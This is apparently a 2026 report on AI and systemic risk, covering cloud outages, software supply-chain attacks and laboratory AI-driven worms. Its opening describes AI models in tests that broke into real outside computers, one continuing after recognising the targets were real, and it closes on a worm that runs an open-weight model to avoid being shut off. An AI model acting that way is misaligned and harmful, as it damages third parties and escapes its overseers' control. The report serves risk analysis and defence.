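The earliest incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected them either. Spot checks would not have helped much, because reading 1,000 of the records at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding one of the six runs. An automatic alarm on any connection to the outside world would have been far more effective. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the incidents.

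The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The oldest recognised in its written reasoning that they were real, but continued. The second considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped. Anthropic sees some reason for optimism in this pattern but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. In any case, a containment plan that depends on the model recognising whether it is in a simulation would be a bad one.

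These tests were in one respect riskier than a public release. Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products, to measure everything the models could do. It now accepts that this is safe only if the test environment is properly sealed. Outside firms that run tests would have to take the same care, just as the security of Mythos Preview depended on a contractor.

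The European Commission has treated the incidents as a possible breach of the EU's AI Act and sent both companies requests for information in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents these requests as the first test of the Commission's new powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

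The Act exempts research. Officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal tests, but some lawyers doubt that the law covers those tests, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If these lawyers are right, the Act covers a model once a company sells it with its safeguards on, but not an experiment in which the same model, without those safeguards, breaks into a stranger's computers.

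## Outages in systems that depend on shared software

A fault in a shared component can stop work at thousands of organisations at once, even without an attack. The companies that run such components already release most of their program code in stages. Their incident reports explain how faults still got through, often in a settings file or data that nobody thought of as a release. These companies know the most about the failures, but concern about losing customers or being sued may affect what they report.

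### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty file that made Windows computers crash. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the file affected about 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

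CrowdStrike sends its customers two kinds of update. The first is new program code, which the company tests and installs on its own computers, then on those of early adopters, before making it available to everybody. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second is a file that specifies which suspicious behaviour the program should look for. CrowdStrike regarded these files as data, so it sent them to all connected machines at once, and customers could not delay them. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company trusted the file that caused the outage because of a stress test in March, the success of four earlier files of the same type, and an automatic checker.

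None of these could have revealed the fault. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file format had rules for 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. In the tests and the four earlier files, the rule for the 21st accepted anything, so the program never tried to read that piece. The checker was written as if the program supplied all 21. The new file was the first with a specific rule for the 21st, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist. Falcon works inside the core of Windows, where such an error stops the whole computer.

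The faulty code passed every stage of its own release in February because nothing in those stages triggered the fault, and it then ran for almost five months without trouble. Releasing the file that later triggered the fault in stages would have exposed the problem quickly, since the crashes were immediate and obvious. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one machine in a thousand and waited a few minutes, about 8,500 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

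Security companies have good reason to send some updates everywhere at once, because attackers move quickly. But this was a routine file for collecting information about possible new attack methods, and an hour's delay would have done very little harm.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected only the machines that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download a fix. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told staff to start each affected machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Machines with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key, and the outage made it hard for some organisations to get their keys, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. At 15 minutes a machine, repairing all 8.5 million by hand would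 keep 1,000 people busy for a year. The number of Windows machines running Falcon took ten days to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose when to receive them. It also made the program check how many values it has before reading one. Microsoft now requires other security companies in its partner programme to release their updates gradually and monitor the results (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025).

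### Google Cloud, June 2025

Eleven months later, Google had an outage with almost the same structure. A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud services has permission and stays within the customer's limits. The outage disrupted Ventrata's online checkout, and the company's status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), reproduces Google's incident report.

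On 29 May Google began installing new code for Service Control, one region at a time. The code could not handle a policy with blank fields, but no policy triggered the faulty part during the rollout. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google copies these policies around the world within seconds to keep customers' limits the same everywhere, so Service Control crashed in every region.

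Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had already built an off switch for the new code, and they had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. Recovery still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one of the largest regions, because the restarting programs all read from the same database at once and overloaded it. Google's public status page had also failed, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

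Google believes it would have caught the fault if it had used a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects or regions at a time. It promised to require flags for all changes to critical programs and to copy global data more gradually. But people can set flags wrongly. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025) describes an outage of 8 hours and 42 minutes that May, after a configuration change mistakenly disabled a flag.

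### Cloudflare's three outages

Cloudflare uses an AI model to distinguish people from bots on the websites whose traffic it carries. The model relies on a list of traits. A database produces a new list every five minutes, and Cloudflare used to send each one to its whole network immediately.

On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare was gradually changing who had permission to read that database. The change caused duplicate entries, and the list grew past the limit of 200 traits, although Cloudflare normally used only about 60. The program that handles web traffic then crashed instead of keeping the old list. The updated parts of the database produced bad lists while the rest still produced good ones, so the whole network failed and recovered every few minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers at first suspected an attack. Releasing the database change gradually made the fault harder to diagnose, because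 each new list still went everywhere at once. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

On 5 December Cloudflare was changing its filters in stages to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change. The tool did not affect customers, so they switched it off, using a system that reaches every server within seconds. Switching it off triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), the websites affected accounted for 28% of its web traffic, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes. Customers on a newer version of the same program were unaffected, so running two versions limited the damage that day, although both had malfunctioned in November.

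Cloudflare then made preventing such failures its first priority, through a programme called "Fail Small". By spring 2026, most configuration changes went out in stages and were reversed automatically if something broke, according to Cloudflare (2026). A program that cannot read a new file now keeps using the old one. The company also built emergency routes into 18 key services, because its own security systems had blocked engineers from the tools they needed during the outages. More than 200 staff practised using the emergency routes in April.

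This work caused an outage of its own in February 2026, when Cloudflare automated the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to manage, which staff had done by hand. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new program left one value blank in its request, so the server replied with every customer's addresses and the program began to delete them all. It had withdrawn 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks of addresses when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Cloudflare needed about five hours from the start of the outage to restore them all, because the program had also deleted some customers' settings.

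The program withdrew the blocks one at a time, at about 22 a minute, and would have taken over three hours to withdraw them all. Three-quarters of them were spared because the program was slow and somebody noticed the problem in time. An automatic limit of 100 withdrawals would have stopped it in under five minutes, and Cloudflare is planning a safeguard of this kind. Safety improvements need the same testing as any other upgrade.

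### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

In its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) attributes its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 to a dormant timing fault in its automation, not to a recent change.

Other programs find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, by looking up its address in a directory. One program writes plans for the directory entry, and three independent copies of another program carry them out. That night one copy was unusually slow. While it worked on an old plan, a second copy applied a newer one and started to delete outdated plans. The slow copy then replaced the new plan with its old one. The clean-up deleted that old plan while it was in use, which left the entry empty, and the automation could not repair it.

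Engineers restored the entry in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption continued for another 12. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and had to register them again. The queue was so long that registrations expired before the system could complete them, and then joined the queue again. AWS had no procedure for this, and its engineers eventually cleared the queue by restricting new work and restarting machines. Waymo had a similar backlog in San Francisco when its cars' requests for help arrived faster than staff could answer.

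Automatic safeguards then made the outage worse. New virtual machines started before their network connections were ready, so working equipment failed health checks and was removed from service. Engineers had to switch off some of the automatic removal. The outage also affected other regions. Some customers of a data service could not log in anywhere in the world because the service relied on a login system in Northern Virginia.

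A staged rollout would probably not have caught the original fault. If the coincidence that caused it happens once in 10 million updates, a rollout covering 100,000 updates has a 1% chance of including it. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It is also limiting how quickly a health check can remove equipment, and building tests of the recovery process. Those changes should help against faults nobody has thought of yet.

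### Trading algorithms that act on one another

Cloud engineers usually had minutes or hours to respond, but algorithms in financial markets react to one another within fractions of a second, and switching the software off does not reverse completed trades.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission set out the causes in a 2013 order against the firm. Knight had installed new code in stages over the preceding days, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. When orders with that flag began to arrive, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran the old function, which no longer detected when an order was complete and so kept trading. That server sent more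 than 4 million orders to fill 212 requests from customers.

Knight installed the new code in stages, but this exposed no problems because no orders used the code until launch day. Before the market opened that day, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to reverse the release by removing the new code from the seven working servers. Flagged orders kept arriving, so those servers began to run the old function as well, and this partial reversal left Knight with a worse combination than either the old system or the new one.

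In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, most of the algorithms apparently worked as their owners intended. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) attributed the start of the crash to a mutual fund company that used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume.

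This created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders push the volume to 30,000 by reselling contracts to one another, it sells 2,700, although there may be no more real buyers than before. The futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes. The fall stopped when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

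The CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed this account the next day. It pointed out that the company's orders were a small part of the trading and that more than half of its sales happened while prices were rising again. The 2010 report had not mentioned Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, but in 2015 American prosecutors and the CFTC put part of the blame on him. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

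Later studies mostly support the view that the large sale mattered, but differ on what turned it into a crash. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell, so these traders probably amplified the crash without starting it. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin blame the large sale and the state of the market, and think it very unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen (2019) stress a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices aligned between connected markets.

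Whichever account is right, testing each algorithm separately would not have predicted the crash. The mutual fund company had carried out a sale of similar size before, over more than five hours, without causing a crash. Regulators responded by introducing automatic trading pauses for individual shares in stages, starting with companies in the S&P 500. These pauses do not require anyone to know why a price fell.

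### AI agents and the outages of November 2026

There is little public evidence of large outages caused by AI agents. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a live system the previous December. The agent decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, and a tool that customers use to track their costs was down for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon called this a user error, because an engineer had wider permissions than intended, and said the same could have happened with any tool. It has since required a second person to review such access. Amazon's explanation is consistent with the concern about integrating algorithms without checks, because the agent's mistake took effect without anyone having to review it.

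CrowdStrike, Google, AWS and Cloudflare did not mention in their incident reports whether AI had written any of the faulty changes. As AI writes more software, this omission will make it harder to tell whether AI's mistakes differ from human ones. Cloudflare now uses AI to check new code against its safety rules and requires extra human review when the AI flags a possible violation.

AI attracted much more suspicion in November 2026, when several large organisations had outages within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe them for the Associated Press:

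- On 11 November Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed worldwide. Microsoft cited a server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer.
- On 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- On 16 November a software bug delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase.
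- On 17 November an internal update disrupted several Apple services, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down during maintenance.

The government and the companies involved have found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI or agents. Hackers did break into an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident. Clusters like this can happen by chance. If 60 large outages a year occurred at random times, more than a quarter of years would include a week with at least five.

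AI played an indirect part in at least one case. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some of the NSA's systems failed to restart after this patching.

Installing a repair everywhere at once is sometimes better than testing it in stages. Suppose a flaw affects a million machines and attackers break into one in 10,000 of the unrepaired ones every hour. An hour of staged testing then allows about 100 break-ins. If an untested repair has a one in 1,000 chance of crashing all the machines, it causes 1,000 crashes on average, so testing is better unless a break-in is at least ten times as bad as a crash. If attackers break into one machine in 100 every hour, the delay allows 10,000 break-ins, and the operator should probably skip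 the staged testing.

AI is likely to raise both numbers. It finds more flaws, so operators install more repairs, and it helps attackers exploit those flaws sooner. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them.

### Which faults would staging have caught?

| Outage | Trigger | Released in stages? | Spread | Recovery |
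|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Reused flag and a missed server | Code yes, first use no | 154 shares in 45 minutes | Knight bore the losses |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | File of detection rules | Code yes, file no | 8.5 million machines | About ten days |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | Policy with blank fields | Code yes, policy no | Every region within seconds | 40 minutes to almost 3 hours |
| AWS, 2025 | Timing fault | No new release | One region, with some effects elsewhere | Over 14 hours |
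| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized list | Database change yes, list no | Whole network | About 3 hours for most traffic |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Switching off a test tool | No | 28% of traffic, within a minute | 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Faulty deletion program | One block at a time, without automatic checks | A quarter of customers' own address blocks | About 5 hours |

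Changes to data or settings that were not released in stages triggered four of the six outages at CrowdStrike, Google, AWS and Cloudflare. In all four, the change broke machines almost immediately, so sending it to a few machines first would very likely have exposed the fault. Automatic checks between batches would also have stopped Cloudflare's deletions in February much earlier.

Staging is less certain to have helped Knight. If the company had first sent a few flagged orders to one server chosen at random, it would have had only a one-in-eight chance of picking the faulty one. It needed a small test on every server, or a simple check that all eight were running the same code. Staging would have helped even less with the AWS fault, which depended on rare timing, or the flash crash, which depended on what other traders' algorithms were doing.

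The company in the town trial could easily make CrowdStrike's mistake. It might release each new version of the assistant one town at a time but keep the assistant's standing instructions and the supplier's price list on a central server. A change to either would affect every office within seconds, and the company might not consider it an upgrade. A sensible rule would be to release in stages anything that can change what the assistant does.

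Fast channels are also useful for reversing a bad release. OpenAI used one in April 2025 when it changed GPT-4o's instructions overnight to reduce flattery. The company could keep an emergency channel that only restores an earlier version known to work, and release everything new in stages. It would have to restore the code, settings and data together, because Knight made its losses worse by restoring only the code. It should also practise using the channel, since Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers used an off switch on a kind of rule they had never used it on before.

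### The outages that staging prevented

These cases cannot show how well staging works in general, because companies rarely publish the faults it catches. AWS, for example, promises a public summary only for problems with a broad and significant effect on customers. An update that crashes 50 test machines and goes no further will usually appear only in internal records.

If nine out of ten published outages followed unstaged changes, staging might be very effective, or companies might make nine out of ten changes without it. To find out which, researchers would need to know how many staged and unstaged changes the companies made and how many of each were faulty. Microsoft, unusually, has published some of this information in its account of Gandalf, which it says caught 155 critical failures in eight months, nearly all before they reached the main regions.

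The published cases are also a poor sample of companies. CrowdStrike, Google, AWS and Cloudflare explained their failures in enough detail for outsiders to learn from them. Apple and JPMorgan Chase gave only brief explanations in November 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether they released the faulty changes in stages. Regulators could improve the evidence by asking operators of widely shared software to report near misses, as airline pilots already do, and the total number of changes they make.

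## Incidents in which malicious code spread through trusted software

CrowdStrike's faulty file reached 8.5 million computers in little over an hour because those machines accepted whatever the company sent. An attacker who breaks into such a company can send malicious code the same way, whereas breaking into thousands of organisations one at a time would take years. Most organisations have some defence against outsiders, but it usually lets a supplier's update through because the update comes from the expected source and carries the supplier's digital signature, which shows who issued it.

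Integrating software increases the number of suppliers a firm depends on. A modern program may include hundreds of free code packages maintained by volunteers, and each package may include others, so a firm can be running packages it has never heard of.

### NotPetya and SolarWinds

In 2017 many Ukrainian firms filed their taxes with an accounting program called M.E.Doc. Hackers got into its maker's update system and added a backdoor, a hidden way in, to several updates from April onwards. On 27 June they used the backdoor to send NotPetya, a worm that wiped computers while displaying a fake ransom demand. Within hours it spread around the world through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, and the American and British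 governments blamed Russia's military.

A short trial of the updates would have found nothing, because the backdoor did no visible harm for about ten weeks. However, quickly installing Microsoft's March fix for a Windows flaw would have closed one of the routes NotPetya used to spread between machines. The worm could also spread using stolen passwords.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. From March 2020, the company unknowingly sent out Orion updates containing a backdoor, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The code lay dormant for up to two weeks before it contacted the attackers, whom the American government identified as Russian foreign intelligence. The attackers then went deeper into the networks of only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security firm FireEye found the backdoor in December, after its staff investigated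 an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

A week-long trial would also have missed this, and a longer one might not have done much better. The attackers pursued about 0.6% of the customers who installed the backdoor, so a trial among 100 of those customers chosen at random would have had less than a 50% chance of including a target. The chance would have been lower still in an ordinary town.

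### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing data, included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping its overworked maintainer and gained the right to publish new versions. Two of these versions contained a backdoor. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates them to late February and 9 March 2024. The attacker disguised most of the malicious code as test files and put another piece only in the packaged download, so a volunteer reading the project's public code would have seen nothing obviously wrong.

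The backdoor targeted SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. SSH does not use XZ directly, but several versions of Linux had modified SSH in a way that made it load XZ. The backdoor would probably have let the attacker run commands on any affected server reachable from the internet.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his test system were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both problems to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first malicious version appeared.

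### Did staging or luck stop it?

Linux software reaches users in stages. In Debian, one of the main versions of Linux, a new program first goes to "unstable", which enthusiasts and developers use. After some days it moves to "testing", and it joins the stable version only at the next major release. Freund, who was using unstable, wrote that "luckily" few versions of Linux had adopted the new XZ, and that most of those were pre-releases. Linux Compatible lists repairs for Debian testing, Fedora 40 (then a pre-release), Arch, Gentoo and Kali. Even this list overstates the danger, because the backdoor assembled itself only in software packaged the way Debian or Fedora packages it.

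The XZ backdoor did little harm mainly because the new version reached Linux machines in stages. If every Linux machine had received it in February, many of the world's servers would have been exposed for five weeks before Freund discovered the backdoor.

Staged release deserves less credit for the discovery itself. The backdoor had already passed from unstable to testing. Other people had seen the memory errors, and the attacker responded by offering "fixes", some of which went into the March version. That upgrade between stages helped to hide the evidence that the first stage had produced. Freund found the backdoor because he was measuring small differences in speed and the attacker's code was slow. He wrote in his report that he is not a security researcher.

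Testers also had limited time to find the backdoor. The attacker was lobbying to get the new XZ into Fedora 40 and a long-term version of Ubuntu, another popular Linux system. Both were due in late April, about nine weeks after the first malicious version of XZ. If testers had a 20% chance of finding the backdoor each week, they had an 87% chance of finding it in time, but only a 37% chance if the weekly chance was 5%.

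A single case cannot show which figure is closer. But a backdoor without the half-second delay would have been much harder to find, and flaws without symptoms can last for years. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of a large code library, found that half of the library's recorded flaws took about 71 months or longer to become public. Most of those flaws were accidents that nobody was trying to hide.

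### Worms in the npm library

The library in that study, npm, is where programmers get ready-made packages of JavaScript, the main language of websites. In early September 2025, an attacker tricked one maintainer into giving away his login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other packages that together have over 2 billion downloads a week. The code redirected cryptocurrency payments. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the malicious versions were available for about two hours. The attacker seems to have made very little money.

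The Shai-Hulud worm appeared a week later. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole the developer's login details and used them to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages, which other developers then installed. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 infected packages. They included some from CrowdStrike, according to CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).

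A second version in November infected hundreds more packages, including some from the software companies Zapier, PostHog and Postman (BeyondMachines). The company Trust Wallet said that thieves who stole about $8.5 million from its users in December had probably used secrets exposed in that outbreak.

The attacks have continued in 2026. On 11 May an attacker took about six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of website-building tools, according to the timeline in Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm*. In July Microsoft found malicious code in the packages of AsyncAPI, a project that the November worm had already hit.

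ChainDrop, a worm that appeared on 4 August, began with one maintainer's account. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that it infected more than 430 npm packages, including some from Deliveroo and the software company Qlik. The security firm StepSecurity counted 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions (BTW Media), while its competitor Aikido counted at least 868 packages but only about 1,380 versions (CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*).

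The figure of two billion installs a month covers all versions of the packages, not just the infected ones. If the infected versions had all been available for three hours, and every install in that time had taken the newest version, there would have been about 8 million infected installs. The real number was probably much lower, because many projects stay on a version they have already chosen, and one company's servers may install the same package hundreds of times a day.

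Some of ChainDrop's infected packages carried valid proof that they came from the project's own release system, because the attacker was using that system. Automatic scanning also misses some malicious code. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September, four new npm releases got past npm's scanners even though they contained a worm that researchers had already documented.

These worms clearly had a reproduction number above one at first, since one stolen account often led to several more. The outbreaks ended after npm removed the packages and after the package owners cancelled the stolen login details.

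### Attacks on AI tools

LiteLLM is a free shared component that lets other software use many companies' AI models through one connection. It is an attractive target for attackers because the computers that run it often hold the keys to several paid services.

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the equivalent of npm for the programming language Python. The company's leaders say the exposure lasted about 40 minutes (Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*), but according to a timeline from the security firm Integrity360, PyPI blocked downloads almost three hours after the first version appeared. Staff at the company FutureSearch found the attack because a mistake in the malicious code crashed one of their machines, so a more careful attacker would have had more time. The names of affected companies became known only in August, according to G DATA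 (2026).

LiteLLM was attacked again in October, after it had strengthened its defences. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, explains that the company had accidentally published a master key in May and removed the file without cancelling the key. An attacker used the key to take over the company's code, and LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published a malicious version. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times in two hours. Within a few more hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon accounts to see which AI models the accounts could access.

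No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting break-in by 26 October. This is weak evidence that nobody suffered one, since the victims of the March attack became known only after five months.

Attackers also target skills, which are add-ons that teach AI agents new tasks and may be little more than a page of instructions. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied useful skills and added malicious code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. Checking a skill before installing it does not protect against this method. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the skill itself never changed. It relied on an outside package, and the malicious version of that package did not yet exist when a reviewer would have checked the skill.

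The town trial's assistant would probably depend on components like these. Malicious code in one of them could cause observers to lose control of the assistant in an afternoon, even after months of watching it and without the company releasing anything.

### How quickly people find bad packages

If people usually find malicious versions within hours, users can avoid most of them by waiting a few days before installing anything new, which programmers call a cooldown. The best data on cooldowns come from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used stolen login details to publish malicious versions of existing packages.

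| Waiting period | Malicious versions avoided, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One day | 36 |
| Seven days | 40 |

Half of the 41 versions were online for about three hours or less, and none is known to have lasted more than two and a half days. The researcher could not determine when the one remaining version was removed. Nesbitt (2026) reports that William Woodruff, the programmer who popularised cooldowns, had earlier counted ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week.

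These figures leave out attacks that nobody has found, and they mostly concern popular packages, which security firms watch closely. Malicious code in obscure packages can go unnoticed for years. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight npm packages from a campaign that began in August 2023. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole login details from March 2021 until November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads. Waiting a week would not have helped in either case, or with XZ or SolarWinds.

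Cooldowns were rare until recently. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for suggesting upgrades. In the ten months after Dependabot's cooldown appeared, 135 of the projects tried it, and most of those chose to wait seven days. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default.

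### Must somebody go first?

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait before installing new versions are relying on others to get hacked. The people who install first haven't volunteered for this, and many don't know that the cooldown setting exists.

Replying in an online discussion that carlana started about the essay, Woodruff accepts that waiting is a form of free-riding, but says security firms do the work, scanning new packages and earning money by finding malicious code first. He gives LiteLLM as an example of an attack that scanners found without needing a victim. That example is doubtful, since the attack crashed a machine at FutureSearch. His general point is still good, because a scanner can inspect a package without anybody using it.

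Another objection, made by the blogger insanitybit (2025), is that past detection times may be a poor guide to what would happen if everyone waited. Attackers could make their code lie dormant for longer than the usual cooldown, so that early victims would not notice it in time. The SolarWinds attackers' code lay dormant for up to two weeks. Dormancy would be less effective against scanners, though attackers can also try to hide their code from those.

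Paterson would prefer npm and PyPI to hold every new version in a queue before anyone can install it. Scanners and willing testers could examine it there, and the maintainers would get advance notice of the release, so an honest maintainer who had not made it would raise the alarm. Debian has worked roughly this way for decades, holding new programs for two to ten days before they enter testing. Woodruff agrees that a queue is the better design but thinks it would be hard to introduce, since somebody at the library would have to decide which urgent repairs may skip it.

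A library could also use a staged rollout. If PyPI had first offered October's LiteLLM version to a random 1% of users, there would have been about 490 downloads in those two hours instead of 49,000. A few people would still bear the risk of going first, but they would not be the same people every time. But detection may be slower with fewer victims, so staged rollouts would work best alongside scanners.

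### The cost of waiting

Many software updates fix security flaws, and attackers can find those flaws by studying the patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will make this much faster, and advises firms to measure how long their patches take to reach every machine. But *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) warns that news of attacks through updates will make firms test patches for longer or even avoid installing them.

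Suppose, for illustration, that attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, and that a firm that leaves an exploited flaw open has a 1% chance of a break-in each day. Waiting three days to repair it adds a risk of about 3%. If the firm cannot tell which flaws attackers will exploit, the average added risk for each repair is

0.014 × 3% = 0.042%

or about one in 2,400. Even if a three-day wait caught every malicious release, waiting would be the safer choice only if more than one repair in 2,400 were itself malicious. For a well-run project the true rate is probably lower, so it makes sense to install security repairs quickly. For an upgrade that only adds a new button, there is no flaw to leave open, and the firm may as well wait.

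Dependabot's three-day wait does not apply to security updates, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). This exception depends on someone reporting that an upgrade fixes a flaw, and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. An attacker could also invent a flaw to rush people into installing a malicious update.

Automatic checks can also block genuine repairs. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional rule in pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, that blocks a new version if it has weaker proof of origin than an earlier one. The rule stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages from installing. Fourteen of these were blocked because of a single genuine security repair that a maintainer had published by hand. The rule also flagged 17 of the 41 malicious versions, but the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding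 the missing proof.

### Wide reach without lasting control

| Attack | Reach | What it did | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Firms in dozens of countries | Wiped computers | Hours, but the backdoor was about ten weeks old |
| SolarWinds | 18,000 customers | Spied on about 100 companies and nine agencies | Almost nine months |
| XZ Utils | Mostly test versions of Linux | No known use | Five weeks |
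| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Over 500 packages | Stole login details | Days at most |
| ChainDrop | 430 to 868 packages | Stole login details | Within a day |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 49,000 downloads | Stole login details | About two hours |

These attacks show that one stolen account or neglected key can be enough to reach thousands of organisations in a few hours. None of them gave anyone lasting control of society's systems. The SolarWinds attackers came closest to lasting access, but they used it to spy on organisations rather than run them. NotPetya's makers had so little control over their worm that it also hit Russian companies.

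Most of the attackers wanted money or information, so the fact that they didn't take control is weak evidence about what an attacker who wanted control could achieve. The XZ backdoor might have given one group access to a large share of the world's servers, and nobody knows how long the group could have kept it.

Recovery also depended on having clean data to restore from. NotPetya wiped nearly every copy of the records Maersk's computers used to check who was allowed to log in. The company found one intact copy in its Ghana office, where a power cut had taken the server offline before the worm reached it.

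## Laboratory experiments on AI-driven worms, and the argument that malicious code could take over

The makers of NotPetya and the npm worms decided in advance how their code would spread. In 2026 researchers built worms that use an AI model to work out how to enter each new system, and released them inside closed networks. Such experiments can show how fast a worm spreads and which barriers stop it. They don't reliably predict how often a real attacker would succeed, because the researchers choose how well the network is defended.

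### A worm that adapts to each machine

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it stops spreading once enough people have repaired the flaws it uses. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that examines each machine, plans an attack for it, and tries something else if the attack fails. The worm runs an open-weight model on the computers it has taken over, so it doesn't need an account that an AI company could shut off.

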